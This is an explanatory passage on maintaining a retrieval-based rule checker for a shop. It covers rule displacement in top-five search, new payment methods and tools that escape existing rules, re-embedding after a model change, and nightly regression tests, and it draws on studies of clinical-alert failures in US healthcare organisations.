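Some changes, such as adding a rule, are risky enough that the shop shouldn't wait for monitoring to reveal a problem. The search returns only five rules, so a new rule can displace an old one. A rule about refunds to store cards could push Rule D from fifth place to sixth, even though nobody has edited Rule D. The shop should therefore run the tests for existing rules as well as the new one.

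The release of new codes can also cause faults, and it was among the most frequent causes in a collection of 68 faults that Wright and colleagues studied from 14 US healthcare organisations. At one medical centre, an alert recommended blood tests for patients taking carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug. When a new brand, Equetro, came out, staff added it to the drug list but not to the alert, so doctors got no reminder for patients who took it. After the varenicline case, Wright, Nelson and their co-authors recommended an automatic notice whenever a new drug enters the database, with a flag if it is a new form of an existing one. The shop could do the same for payment methods. If it starts to accept instalment accounts, whoever maintains Rule D should decide whether the rule covers them.

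If the shop changes its embedding model, it has to embed all 400 rules again, because embeddings from different models aren't comparable. Any rule it overlooks will get meaningless scores. The shop also has to use labelled requests to retune any similarity threshold or value of k that it chose for the old model.

Adding a tool, such as one for goodwill payments, can create a way to bypass a rule that is attached only to the existing tools. Removing something can be just as risky, as in the case of the discontinued clinic in Oregon.

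Opinions differ on how often to test. In their 2016 study, Wright and colleagues recommended testing new and existing alerts after every change to the alerts and every major software upgrade. Kassakian and colleagues agreed that alerts should be tested after direct edits, but considered it impractical to test after every change elsewhere in a hospital's records system because such changes are so frequent.

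The shop has an easier task, since a computer can search 400 rules for each of its 8,000 test requests without using the judge. The shop could run those searches every night and compare the results with the previous night's. Only requests whose selected rules had changed would need to go to the judge. The comparison would also detect the effects of changes by other departments that the people who run the checker may not hear about.
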